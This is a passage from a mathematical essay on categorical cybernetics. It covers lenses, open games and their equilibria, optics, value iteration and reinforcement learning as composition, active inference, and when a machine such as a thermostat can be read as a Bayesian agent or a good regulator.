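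Another reply is that the abstraction separates what gradient-based learning needs from what neural networks happen to have. Boolean circuits are the best evidence for this, but Wilson and Zanasi had already published a learning method for them in 2020, so the framework fitted a known method rather than predicting a new one. Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a Python library based on their lenses, which reached about the same accuracy as Keras, a mainstream tool, on a standard set of handwritten digits. That suggests the lenses compute the right gradients, but gives no reason to expect that describing a network this way helps it learn.

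Fong and colleagues hope that laws like those programmers impose on lenses could identify the learners that learn well. One such law is that writing back the value just read changes nothing. The natural counterpart for a learner is that if the training pair already matches the prediction, the parameter stays the same and the request equals the input. Gradient descent with squared error satisfies this because the gradient is then 0. Programmers also often require that reading after writing returns the value just written. For a learner, this would mean that a single update makes the prediction correct. The heating model fails this requirement because it predicts 4.76 instead of 5. A useful law would have to allow gradual improvement, so it would need to refer to a distance between outputs, which the category of learners does not contain.

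## Open games

A learner trains on correct outputs, but a player in a game has none to copy. How good a move is depends on what the other players do, so we can't find the best move in one part of a game by studying that part alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But if the two play the game repeatedly, cooperation can be an equilibrium too.

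The equilibria of a large game are therefore not just combinations of the equilibria of its parts. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) can still build large games from small ones because it describes each part by its equilibria relative to a context, which summarises the rest of the game.

### Selection functions

Suppose a player chooses from a set Y of moves, and each move leads to an outcome in a set R. From the player's point of view, the rest of the game is a function k: Y → R. A selection function assigns to each k the set of moves the player finds acceptable. When outcomes are numbers, the usual selection function is argmax, which selects the moves y with the highest k(y).

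Other selection functions do not require numerical outcomes. Let two players each choose A or B, and let each player's outcome be the other's choice. One selection function picks the moves with y = k(y), so its player is a matcher, who wants to make the same choice as the other player. Another picks the moves with y ≠ k(y), so its player is a mismatcher, who wants to make a different choice. Two matchers have the equilibria (A, A) and (B, B), and two mismatchers have (A, B) and (B, A). A matcher and a mismatcher have no equilibrium. Their game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

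The basic piece of a game is a single decision, in which a player observes something and then chooses a move. For example, suppose a controller sees the temperature of the room, turns the heater on or off, and earns 1 if the room is mild at the next step and 0 otherwise. A strategy gives a setting for each of the three temperatures, so there are 2³ = 8 strategies. If the room is cold, turning the heater on earns 1 and turning it off earns 0, so the four strategies that turn it on in a cold room are optimal, whatever setting they give at other temperatures. If the room is mild, neither setting keeps it mild, so all eight are optimal.

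### What an open game contains

An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of

- a set Σ of strategies, with one entry for each player if there are several;
- a play function P: Σ × X → Y, which turns an observation into a move;
- a coutility function C: Σ × X × R → S, which turns the outcome into a value for whoever moved earlier;
- a best-response relation on Σ for each context.

A context is a pair (x, k), where x in X is what happened in the past and k: Y → R gives an outcome for every possible move. In a given context, the best-response relation holds between strategy profiles σ and σ′ if each player's strategy in σ′ is a best choice when everyone else follows σ. An equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a best response to itself. Later papers often record only the set of equilibria for each context.

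For a fixed strategy, the play and coutility functions form a lens. An open game therefore resembles a learner, with strategies in place of weights and an equilibrium condition in place of an update rule.

Ghani, Hedges and their coauthors explain coutility with an example about buying champagne. You give a friend money and ask him to buy a bottle. He decides what to do with the money, gets something back from the shop, and hands you a bottle. The bottle is his coutility and your outcome. In a single decision, the set S of coutilities has only one element, so the player hands nothing back.

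The backward part of the lens carried a real temperature reading when we connected the thermostat to the room, but in an open game it carries hypothetical outcomes, because k also gives the payoffs of moves that nobody will make.

### Composing games

Suppose a game G is followed by a game H, whose observations are G's moves. A strategy of the composite is a pair (σ, τ). In the context (x, k), we check each part in a context of its own:

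- H starts from the move that G actually makes, P_G(σ, x), and has the payoff function k;
- G starts from x and has the payoff function k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

To calculate k′(y), we apply H's strategy τ to y, look up the outcome, and pass it back through H's coutility function. The pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium if each strategy is an equilibrium in its own context.

When two games run in parallel, each game's context holds the other's strategy fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the second player defects, the first player's context is the function that gives a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Any number of maximising decisions in parallel have exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary simultaneous game.

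We can combine sequential and parallel composition. For example, a game in which a tyre monopolist sets a price, and two car makers see it and then choose their output at the same time, is one decision followed by two parallel ones. To complete a game, we add a component without players that computes the payoffs from the moves and sends them back.

### An empty threat

A firm can enter a market or stay out. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives both firms 1, or fight a price war, which gives both −1.

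In the basic construction, a player's options can't depend on earlier moves, so we let the incumbent choose between accommodating and fighting even if the entrant stays out, in which case both choices lead to the payoffs (0, 2). The entrant has two strategies. The incumbent has four, because each of its strategies specifies a response to both of the entrant's possible moves.

| Incumbent's answer to entry | Entrant's payoff from entering | Entrant's best move | Incumbent's best answer to that move |
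|---|---|---|---|
| accommodate | 1 | enter | accommodate |
| fight | −1 | stay out | either, since both give it 2 |

Each row gives two equilibria, which differ only in the incumbent's meaningless choice after "stay out". Four of the eight strategy pairs are equilibria, and they amount to the game's two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. This threat is empty, because fighting would lower the incumbent's payoff by 2 if the entrant did enter. The second is still an equilibrium of the composite because we check the incumbent's strategy only at the move the entrant actually makes.

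A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be optimal from every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) obtains it by adding an operator that conditions a game H on a set A. A strategy of the conditioned game gives a strategy of H for each element of A, and it is an equilibrium only if all of these are equilibria of H. If we condition the incumbent's choice on the set {enter, stay out}, its answer to entry has to be optimal even when the entrant stays out. The incumbent must then accommodate, so the entrant enters, and the threat is no longer part of an equilibrium. The 2017 paper also makes the founding paper's rule for sequential composition stricter by requiring the second game to be in equilibrium after every move that some strategy of the first could make.

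### Chance and private information

Matching pennies has no equilibrium unless the players can randomise. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies*, leave the play function deterministic and let an equilibrium be a probability distribution over strategies. They build matching pennies from two one-player games in parallel. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the mismatcher's is the negative of this. If q is above ½, the matcher's best choice is p = 1, but then the mismatcher prefers q = 0. At least one player can gain by changing their probability unless p = q = ½, which is therefore the only equilibrium.

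*Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) also allows random events and private information. Ordinary lenses do not work here because composing them uses the forward function twice, once to produce a move and again to pass the payoff back. If that function is random, the two results may differ. The paper instead uses lenses with a memory M. The forward part takes X to a distribution on M × Y, and the backward part uses the stored value and the outcome to produce a distribution on S.

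A Bayesian context includes a hidden state that can be correlated with what the players observe. Without this state, a player's best move could depend on how we group the players. Suppose the second and third of three players see the same coin toss and copy it, and the first player bets on whether their moves will match. If we combine the second and third players first, their moves match with certainty. If we combine the first and second players first, a simple context, which has no hidden state, draws the third player's observation separately, so the moves match with probability ½.

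A Bayesian agent has correct prior probabilities, updates them on what it observes, and maximises its expected payoff. In one of Bolt and colleagues' examples, two coins favour the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails, and each coin lands on that side 75% of the time. The agent tosses one coin and has to guess how the other landed. If the agent's coin shows heads, the probability that the coins favour heads is ¾, so the other coin shows heads with probability ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝, and the agent should guess heads.

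A Bayesian agent's choice must be optimal after every observation that has positive probability, which gives another way to remove the empty threat. Suppose the entrant's decision goes wrong one time in a hundred, so a firm that means to stay out sometimes enters by accident. The incumbent then has to plan for entry, and its only optimal response is to accommodate. Bolt and colleagues point out that without such mistakes, the basic sequential construction gives ordinary Nash equilibria rather than subgame-perfect ones.

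### Repeated games

The 2017 paper defines an infinitely repeated game as one round followed by the whole repeated game, conditioned on the moves in that round. A strategy for the repeated game assigns a one-round strategy to every finite list of past moves, so it is a behaviour tree for the interface Σy^Y, where Σ is the set of one-round strategies and Y the set of moves. The payoff can be any function of the infinite sequence of moves.

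Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. The table gives a player's payoffs in a round before anyone has defected.

| Move | Payoff if the game ends here | Payoff if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2 | 2 + 18 = 20 |
| defect | 3 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The round is the same open game in both columns, but the context and the best move differ. After a defection, the future is worth 9 whatever a player does, so defecting is best. The strategies are therefore in equilibrium after every history.

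This definition compares strategies that differ in a single round, which is enough for payoffs like these but not for every payoff function. Suppose one player chooses a or b in every round and gets 1 if b occurs infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a counts as an equilibrium, because changing one move never changes the payoff, even though always choosing b would earn 1.

### Approximate equilibrium

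Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, defines a strategy as an approximate equilibrium for a payoff function k if it is an exact equilibrium for some function that differs from k by at most ε at every point. Usually, a move counts as approximately optimal if its payoff is within ε of the best. For a single maximiser, Ghani's definition allows moves within 2ε of the best, because we can raise the chosen move's payoff by ε and lower the others by ε. In the entry game, fighting gives the incumbent 2 less than its best response to entry, so it becomes approximately optimal when ε reaches 1.

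Errors can grow as payoffs pass backward. If each of ten successive games doubled the payoff it passed back, an error of ε at the end would become 1,024ε at the start. Ghani therefore allows only lenses whose backward part never increases the distance between two payoffs. He proves, to his surprise, that the approximate equilibria of two games in parallel are exactly the pairs of approximate equilibria of the individual games, provided we can always tell whether two moves are the same. He also defines a distance between games and shows that replacing each of two parallel games with one at most ε away changes the combined game by at most ε.

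For sequential games, he proves only that an approximate equilibrium of the whole consists of approximate equilibria of the parts, and he doubts that the converse can be proved. An example shows that the converse is false. Suppose the second game has no players and passes back 0 for one move and 0.1 for another, whatever happens later. For the first game alone, the worse move is an approximate equilibrium at ε = 0.05. But changing the later payoffs cannot affect the payoffs in the composite, so only the better move is an approximate equilibrium there. To get approximate equilibria, we therefore have to approximate before building the payoffs into the game.

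### Do the parts have solutions?

One could object that this theory is not really compositional, because a solution of the whole game is not made from solutions of its parts. The entrant's decision has no equilibrium of its own, since the best move depends on what the incumbent would do, and we have to supply that information ourselves in the context.

In the founding paper, Hedges and his coauthors accept that game theory contains emergent effects and that locally optimal moves need not be globally optimal. But they argue that best responses relative to every possible context do compose, and that a context remains simple however complicated the rest of the game is. Spivak's matrices similarly record a machine's steady states for every input it might receive. For a maximiser with two moves, the complete description is short because it depends only on whether the first move's payoff is higher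 than, lower than or equal to the second's.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of the word "compositional", but it leaves a practical problem.

The rules of composition let us check whether given strategies are in equilibrium, but they don't find the strategies. In parallel play, each player's context depends on the other's strategy, so we have to search for a pair in equilibrium. With ten players and two moves each, there are 1,024 combinations to check. Ghani and colleagues hoped algorithms could exploit the way a game is built, and had begun a Haskell prototype that was a forerunner of the open game engine.

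Completing a game by building in the payoffs also discards information, leaving only the set of strategies and the best responses. The founding paper compares the prisoner's dilemma with a game in which one player chooses among four prizes of different sizes. Both have four strategies, one of which is always the best response, so the theory treats them as the same game despite their different numbers of players. The paper attributes this to its definition of when two games are equal, and notes that a richer category, which keeps track of maps between games, would avoid it.

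### What open games assume about rationality

Players in an open game don't have to maximise anything, since the definition allows any selection function. This generality is useful even when every player is a maximiser, because a group of maximisers need not act like a single maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who each maximise their own payoff both defect, but one person who controlled both players and wanted the highest total would make them cooperate.

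The assumptions about knowledge are stronger. In equilibrium, each player chooses as if they knew the true context, including the other players' strategies. Bayesian agents may be uncertain about facts, such as which way a coin is biased, but their prior probabilities are correct, and their expected payoffs are calculated from the others' actual strategies. Players need no time or effort to work out their best move. The theory doesn't explain how players come to know one another's strategies, or which equilibrium they will reach if there are several. Approximate equilibrium allows small errors in the payoffs, but the players still respond to a context that is nearly right.

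Every context also contains a function that gives the outcome of each possible move. An embedded agent, as we saw at the start, has no such function. Later versions of the theory, which separate the players from the game they play, still give each player one.

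## Agents as controllers of parametrised processes

An open game represents a player and a decision as one component. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) separates them. It describes a process that exchanges signals with its environment along one pair of wires and with a controller along another. The agent is whatever is connected to the second pair.

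Take one hour of heating a room. The room starts the hour at temperature x and ends it at temperature y, and a controller sets the heater's power p. Costs travel the other way. The process receives the cost r of all later hours, adds the cost of this hour, and passes the total s back to the hour before. It also sends a cost q to the controller, which needs it to judge its choice of p. Diagrams show x, y, r and s on horizontal wires and p and q on vertical ones. In the simplest case the process consists of two functions,

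P × X → Y and P × X × R → Q × S,

where each capital letter is the set of values that the matching small letter can take.

| Process | From controller to process | From process to controller | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| heated room | power | cost | thermostat |
| neural network | weights | gradient of the loss | gradient descent |
| game | strategies | payoffs | players |

Hedges (2019), in *From open learners to open games*, had already called the likeness between the last two rows "very striking and unexpected".

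### Optics

Bayesian open games use lenses with a memory, which generalise to optics. An optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) consists of a set M, a forward process from X to M × Y, and a backward process from M × Y′ to X′. The forward process stores something in M, and the backward process uses it.

Two optics count as the same if they differ only in when they process the memory. For example, the heating process could store the starting temperature in Celsius and convert it to Fahrenheit when it calculates the cost, or it could convert first and store the result. Both versions behave the same at the interface. If both parts are ordinary functions, every optic is equivalent to a lens, because the forward part can store its whole input. In a mixed optic, the two parts are different kinds of process. For decisions under uncertainty, the forward part can be random while the backward part works with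 expected payoffs.

Controllers attach to the vertical wires through optics too. Capucci and colleagues' example is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network gives each image a cost, which should be low if the image looks real. When the discriminator evaluates a generated image, both networks receive gradients of the same cost. The generator's controller descends the gradient and the discriminator's controller ascends it. The discriminator also evaluates real images, so it appears twice in the diagram. A copying optic sends the same weights to both appearances and adds the two gradients on the way back, so one controller governs both.

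### Who owns a decision

The controllers of a game's players have to combine into a controller of the whole game. If one player chooses x and another chooses y, the joint selection function accepts (x, y) exactly when each player's selection function accepts their own move with the other's held fixed, as in parallel open games. Capucci and colleagues call this way of combining selection functions the Nash product.

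A joint selection is not always what we want. Suppose one person sets both the heater and the window, with these payoffs:

| | window shut | window open |
|---|---|---|
| heater on | 2 | 0 |
| heater off | 0 | 1 |

In the original theory, these are two decisions in parallel, and the equilibrium condition checks each one separately. The pair (off, open) passes because changing only the heater or only the window lowers the payoff to 0, but the same person could change both and get 2. A single maximising controller on both wires compares all four pairs and accepts only (on, shut). Capucci, Ghani and colleagues met this problem when they tried to express games drawn as trees, and their paper *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) lists the missing notion of a player among the weaknesses of open games.

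We can also draw the prisoner's dilemma in which one person controls both players and makes them cooperate. We attach a single maximiser through an optic that passes the two moves forward and adds the two payoffs on the way back. The process on the horizontal wires, which contains the moves and the payoff table, is the same as in the two-player version.

### Feedback in games and learners

Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, objects that the 2021 games have no agents by their own definition. Gradient descent is a process that we can plug into the vertical wires, but a selection function is only a label on them. The comparison of strategies therefore happens outside the diagram. ("Diegetic" is a term from the study of narrative for what exists inside the story.)

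He solves this by sending back a whole payoff function instead of a single payoff. If a stage of the game turns x into f(x), and u gives the payoff of every possible result, the stage passes back the function that takes x to u(f(x)). Each stage therefore turns feedback about its output into feedback about its input, as a layer does in backpropagation. Another lens then splits the feedback between the players. Given a payoff function u and the current strategies (x, y), it sends the first player u with y fixed and the second player u with x fixed.

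Each player is now also a lens. It sends its strategy forward and turns the payoff function it receives into a set of preferred strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players currently cooperate. The first player's function gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so the player prefers to defect, and so does the other. If both currently defect, both still prefer to defect. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, because each player's current strategy is among its preferred ones, and mutual cooperation is not. Capucci would rather send back the difference between each strategy's payoff and the current payoff, which game theorists call regret, because it resembles a gradient more closely than a set of preferred strategies does. At mutual cooperation, defecting then has the value 1.

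Splitting discards information in games but not in learners. The gradient for two weights is a pair of numbers, one for each weight, so separate controllers lose nothing when each receives its own number. A payoff function for two players covers four pairs of moves, and at mutual defection neither player's share includes mutual cooperation. A coalition that receives the unsplit function can see that both players would gain by changing their moves together. The splitting lens can always break up a coalition, but there is no standard way to form one, because its members would first have to agree how to divide the payoffs.

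### Value iteration

The same optics describe a single agent that plans ahead. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a possibly random rule for the next state. A policy gives an action for every state. The value of a state is the total of all future rewards, with each step's reward counting β times as much as the one before.

In *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022), each policy π becomes an optic from (X, ℝ) to (X, ℝ), where X is the set of states and ℝ the real numbers. The forward part takes x to the next state. The backward part takes an estimate r of the next state's value to U(x, π(x)) + βr, where U is the reward. An estimate V of all the values is itself an optic, which receives a state and returns a number. Composing the two gives

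V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(next state),

which is the standard formula for improving an estimate of the policy's value. The slogan "value improvement is optic precomposition" means that we improve V by putting the policy's optic in front of it.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount factor β is 0.9. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to B for a reward of 0. In state B, it stays and receives a reward of 2 at every step. Value iteration starts from an estimate of 0 for both states. In each sweep, it chooses the best policy for the current estimate and then composes the estimate with that policy's optic.

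| Sweep | Value of staying in A | Value of moving to B | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| limit | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The best action in A changes from staying to moving at the third sweep. Each new optic goes in front of the earlier ones, so the three optics form a three-step plan. From A, the plan is to move to B and then collect 2 twice. With only one or two steps left, moving would yield no more reward than staying.

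Policy iteration uses the same optics in a different order, composing with one policy's optic until the estimate settles before changing the policy. If the initial policy is to stay, the estimates settle at 10 for A and 20 for B. Moving from A would then be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than 10, so the policy changes, and the next round of estimates gives the final values.

Composition does not explain how the agent chooses the policy. To decide what to do in state A, the agent needs the estimates for both A and B, but an optic's backward part receives only one number, for the state that the forward part reached. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, confirm that no optic gives the policy-improvement step, although control theorists treat policy evaluation and policy improvement as similar operations.

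Composition does not explain why the estimates converge either. In the example, each sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9, taking it from 20 to 18, 16.2 and 14.58. The usual proof depends on this shrinking, so it needs a way to measure the distance between estimates. In 2022, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto did not know whether optics in general can have a suitable distance. Their composition also joins steps in time, so it does not cover continuous time. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) instead joins whole decision processes at their entrances and exits. It runs value iteration inside each process and passes the value at an entrance back to the exit that leads there.

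### Learning from samples

Value iteration requires the rewards and transitions in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent has to discover them by acting. Two standard methods, SARSA and Q-learning, keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. Suppose the table gives 1 for staying in A and 0 for moving. The agent stays, receives a reward of 1, and then moves as an experiment. SARSA uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so its new estimate for staying is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action in the table, so its new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Both methods then adjust the old entry part of the way towards the new estimate.

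In the 2024 construction, SARSA's estimate comes from a lens whose parameter is a sample consisting of a state, an action, a reward r, the next state and the next action. The lens's forward map picks out the next state and action, and its backward map sends their value v to r + βv. Q-learning compares several entries of the table, so its estimate does not come from a lens of this kind.

The function that calculates the estimate then becomes the backward part of a second lens, which Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the model. This part turns a sample into a change to the table, and the forward part turns the table into a policy. Q-learning also fits, because the model needs only the function. The model controls the agent along the vertical wires, while the agent exchanges states, actions and rewards with its environment along the horizontal ones.

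Many other methods are special cases. If the environment ignores the agent's actions and replays recorded experience, the agent is learning offline. If actions don't affect later states, the task is a bandit problem, such as choosing between slot machines. If there is only one possible action, the system only learns to predict rewards, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest calling it an observer instead of an agent. They present this coverage as strong evidence that the approach is natural. The examples show that one notation covers many known algorithms, but they do not use the notation to derive a new algorithm or guarantee.

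### Beliefs and bodies

Toby Smithe's work adds beliefs. Smithe (2022), in *Polynomial Life*, uses Bayesian lenses, whose forward part predicts observations from a hidden state. The backward part takes a prior belief and an observation and returns an updated belief. Suppose frost has probability ½, and the room is cold with probability 0.8 if there is frost and 0.2 if there is not. A thermometer reads "cold" with probability 0.9 in a cold room and 0.1 in a warm one. When it reads "cold", the thermometer's lens raises the probability of a cold room from 0.5 to 0.9. The weather's lens then gives frost the probability

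0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Applying Bayes' rule directly to the frost and the reading gives the same answer. Smithe states this as a general theorem, so a system with many layers of prediction can update each layer separately.

A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a score that measures how well it performs in a given context. The score of a composite is the sum of the scores of its parts, each in its own context. One such score is the free energy,

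F = (expected value of −ln p(observation | state) under the new belief) + (distance of the new belief from the prior),

where the distance is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the thermometer reads "cold" when the prior probability of a cold room is 0.5. If the system ignores the reading and keeps the belief 0.5, the free energy is 1.20. If it updates to 0.9, the free energy falls to 0.69, the lowest value that any belief can reach.

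Active inference extends this idea to action, so a system can change the world to match its beliefs as well as adjust its beliefs to match the world. A thermostat that firmly predicts a mild room can make the prediction come true by turning on the heater. Smithe describes the system's body with a polynomial, whose positions are the shapes the body can take and whose directions are the sensations possible in each shape. He defers the proofs of the main results to later papers.

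In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) defines an agent with interface p as a generative model paired with a controller. The generative model is a random machine with interface p that represents how the agent expects its surroundings to respond. The controller is a system with interface [p, y], the polynomial whose positions are the closed connections for p. Together they form a closed system, which the agent can run forward to predict the results of its actions, though the real surroundings may behave differently.

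For an agent that models the room, p is 3y² and [p, y] is 8y³. A controller therefore outputs one of eight rules, each assigning a heater setting to every temperature, and receives a temperature as input. Its state is a probability distribution over the model's states, such as 0.7 for cold, 0.2 for mild and 0.1 for hot. When a temperature arrives, the controller uses its current rule to choose a setting and updates the distribution.

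Polynomial interfaces let the available actions vary. An agent that feeds coins into a jar cannot plan to insert one while the jar is closed, and software could check the plan for such errors before the agent acts. An agent whose model has the interface [q₁ ⊗ q₂, p] can also manage others, by connecting two agents with interfaces q₁ and q₂ into a collective with interface p. Smithe sketches agents whose actions change their own interfaces, such as a person getting on a bicycle. He also proposes writing goals and safety constraints as formal statements, so that one can judge whether an agent satisfies them in a given context. He presents all this as work in progress, with definitions and examples but no implementation.

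### A definition or a position?

Suppose the next temperature of a room depends on the present temperature, the heater and the window. If we put the heater on the vertical wire, the thermostat is the controller. If we put the window there, the controller may be a person or a gust of wind. The function is the same in both diagrams. Capucci and colleagues accept this, and write that agency is "a property of the *model* of a system". Papers also differ in what they call the agent. In the 2021 paper, the agent is whatever is on the vertical wires. In the 2024 account of reinforcement learning, the agent is the process in the middle, and its controller is the model.

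The position still affects the results. It separates what someone chooses from what is given, and it specifies the feedback the chooser receives. It also allows the same prisoner's dilemma to have one owner or two, with opposite outcomes. This is enough for an economist who already knows who the players are.

As a definition of agency, though, it is too broad. A selection function may accept every move, and a controller may keep its parameter fixed whatever feedback it receives. Smithe's definition has the same gap. It describes the controller's update as inference and its output as a policy, but it doesn't require the update to follow Bayes' rule or the policy to serve any goal. A machine that keeps the heater off and never changes its beliefs therefore counts as an agent. To exclude such a machine, we need a condition on how the controller responds to what it receives.

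## When a machine can be read as an agent

Smithe's definition counts a machine as an agent even if it never changes its beliefs. Another approach is to take a finished machine and work out when we may describe it as having beliefs and goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls on mathematicians to define both precisely enough to measure them in a machine. Much of the existing work follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the choice to treat a system as a rational agent the "intentional stance".

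### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that has states and inputs. To read it as a reasoner, an observer chooses

- a set of hidden states for the beliefs to be about;
- a model κ, which gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that the hidden state h changes to h′ while the machine receives the input s;
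- an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each state x of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden states.

The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. When the input s takes the machine from x to x′, we need

ψ(x′)(h′) = Σ ψ(x)(h) κ(h′, s | h) / (probability of s, given ψ(x) and κ),

where the sum runs over h. If the machine is random, this must hold for every state it could enter.

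One of their machines stores a whole number k, adding 1 when it receives "heads" and subtracting 1 when it receives "tails". We can read it as working out which of two coins produces its inputs. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each extra head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 3, so ψ gives that coin the probability 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). This is 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2. Bayes' rule also moves the probability from 0.75 to 0.9 after another head, since 0.75 × 0.75/(0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9.

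A machine that counts heads and tails separately has this interpretation too, because the counts determine their difference. It also has a second interpretation, in which the coin can have any bias and all biases are equally likely at first. After two heads, the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.7 in the first interpretation and 0.75 in the second. Both interpretations are consistent, and the machine's dynamics favour neither.

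Beliefs can also be consistent but wrong, because the condition doesn't depend on the machine's real surroundings. *Math for AI safety* describes a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination, and the drone may reason from that map without error.

The condition is weak in that it allows any belief after an input that had probability zero, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe in that case. For example, we could interpret the thermostat's "on" state as certainty that the room never gets hot and its "off" state as certainty that it never gets cold. A hot reading, which had probability zero under the first belief, then switches the thermostat to the second, and the interpretation is still consistent.

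In another respect it is strict, because all the states that a machine could enter after the same possible input must have the same belief. If a thermostat had even a one-in-a-million chance of entering each of its two states after any reading, "on" and "off" would need identical beliefs.

The ordinary thermostat has no such randomness, but we still can't read it as a Bayesian reasoner with the real room as its model. If it is on and reads "cold", the room must be mild next. If it stays on and reads "mild", the room must be hot next. The state "on" would have to represent both certainty that the room is mild and certainty that it is hot, which is impossible.

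### Adding a goal

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem like the one we solved by value iteration, except that the agent cannot see the state, only inputs that depend on it. An optimal policy therefore assigns an action to each belief about the state.

A Moore machine can be read as solving a POMDP if its beliefs update consistently under a model that includes the effects of its actions, and if its output in each state is the optimal action for the belief that ψ assigns to that state. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for the machine together with the POMDP. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

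A problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978 provides an example of such a machine. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes when that number crosses 0.1188. The machine's actions need only be optimal under the model, so they may serve the goal badly in the real world.

### A good regulator theorem

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies regulators that respond to the state of a system. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, and the simplest of these always respond to the same state in the same way. The "model" is this function from states to responses, which needs no memory or prediction. The theorem doesn't cover good regulators that are more complicated than necessary.

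Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that covers every good regulator but uses a different notion of model. The agent is a Moore machine with readout r and update u. The environment responds to an action a within the same step, so e(y, a) = (y′, s) gives both the environment's next state y′ and the agent's sensor value s. The joint state of agent and environment therefore moves from (x, y) to (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

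An observer chooses a good set G of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R, called a regulating set, that the joint state never leaves once it is there.

Beliefs are now sets of possibilities without probabilities. If the agent is in state x, ψ(x) contains the environment states it considers possible. The map ψ is consistent if, for every x and s,

{y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)) for some y in ψ(x)} ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

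The left side is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the action and the sensor value. The new belief may contain more possibilities than this, so the agent may forget. A second map φ represents the goal, where φ(x) contains the environment states that satisfy the goal while the agent is in state x.

Let ψ(x) be the set of all y with (x, y) in R, and φ(x) the set of all y with (x, y) in G. By the theorem, R is a regulating set for G exactly when ψ is consistent, at least one ψ(x) is non-empty, and ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x. The last condition means that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied. The proof matches the requirements one by one.

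1. The joint state never leaves R exactly when, for every y in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). This is the consistency condition.
2. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is.
3. R lies inside G exactly when each ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator is a model because its responses mirror the system's states. Here we can read the regulator as having a model, with beliefs that it updates. The good set can also concern the agent's own state, such as its body temperature, but the beliefs are still about the environment.

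### What the thermostat believes

To keep the timing we have used so far, let the room report its present temperature and then change. Suppose that cold is in ψ(on). The room's next temperature must then be in the belief of the thermostat's next state, and so on at every later step. Since the pair's cycle passes through all six joint states, both beliefs must contain all three temperatures. Any other starting possibility gives the same result. The smallest consistent map with any possibilities at all is therefore

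ψ(on) = ψ(off) = {cold, mild, hot}.

Virgo and colleagues call such a belief completely uncertain. (A map that assigns the empty set to every state also passes the test, but they call an empty set of possibilities "absurd" because no environment state fits it.) The only regulating set consists of all six joint states, so the thermostat is a good regulator only if every joint state counts as good.

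Now let the thermostat also store its last reading. Each row of the table is one step of the cycle.

| Setting and last reading | Temperatures considered possible | New reading | Room's next temperature | Next setting and last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, cold | cold, mild | cold | mild | on, cold |
| on, cold | cold, mild | mild | hot | on, mild |
| on, mild | hot | hot | hot | off, hot |
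| off, hot | mild, hot | hot | mild | off, hot |
| off, hot | mild, hot | mild | cold | off, mild |
| off, mild | cold | cold | cold | on, cold |

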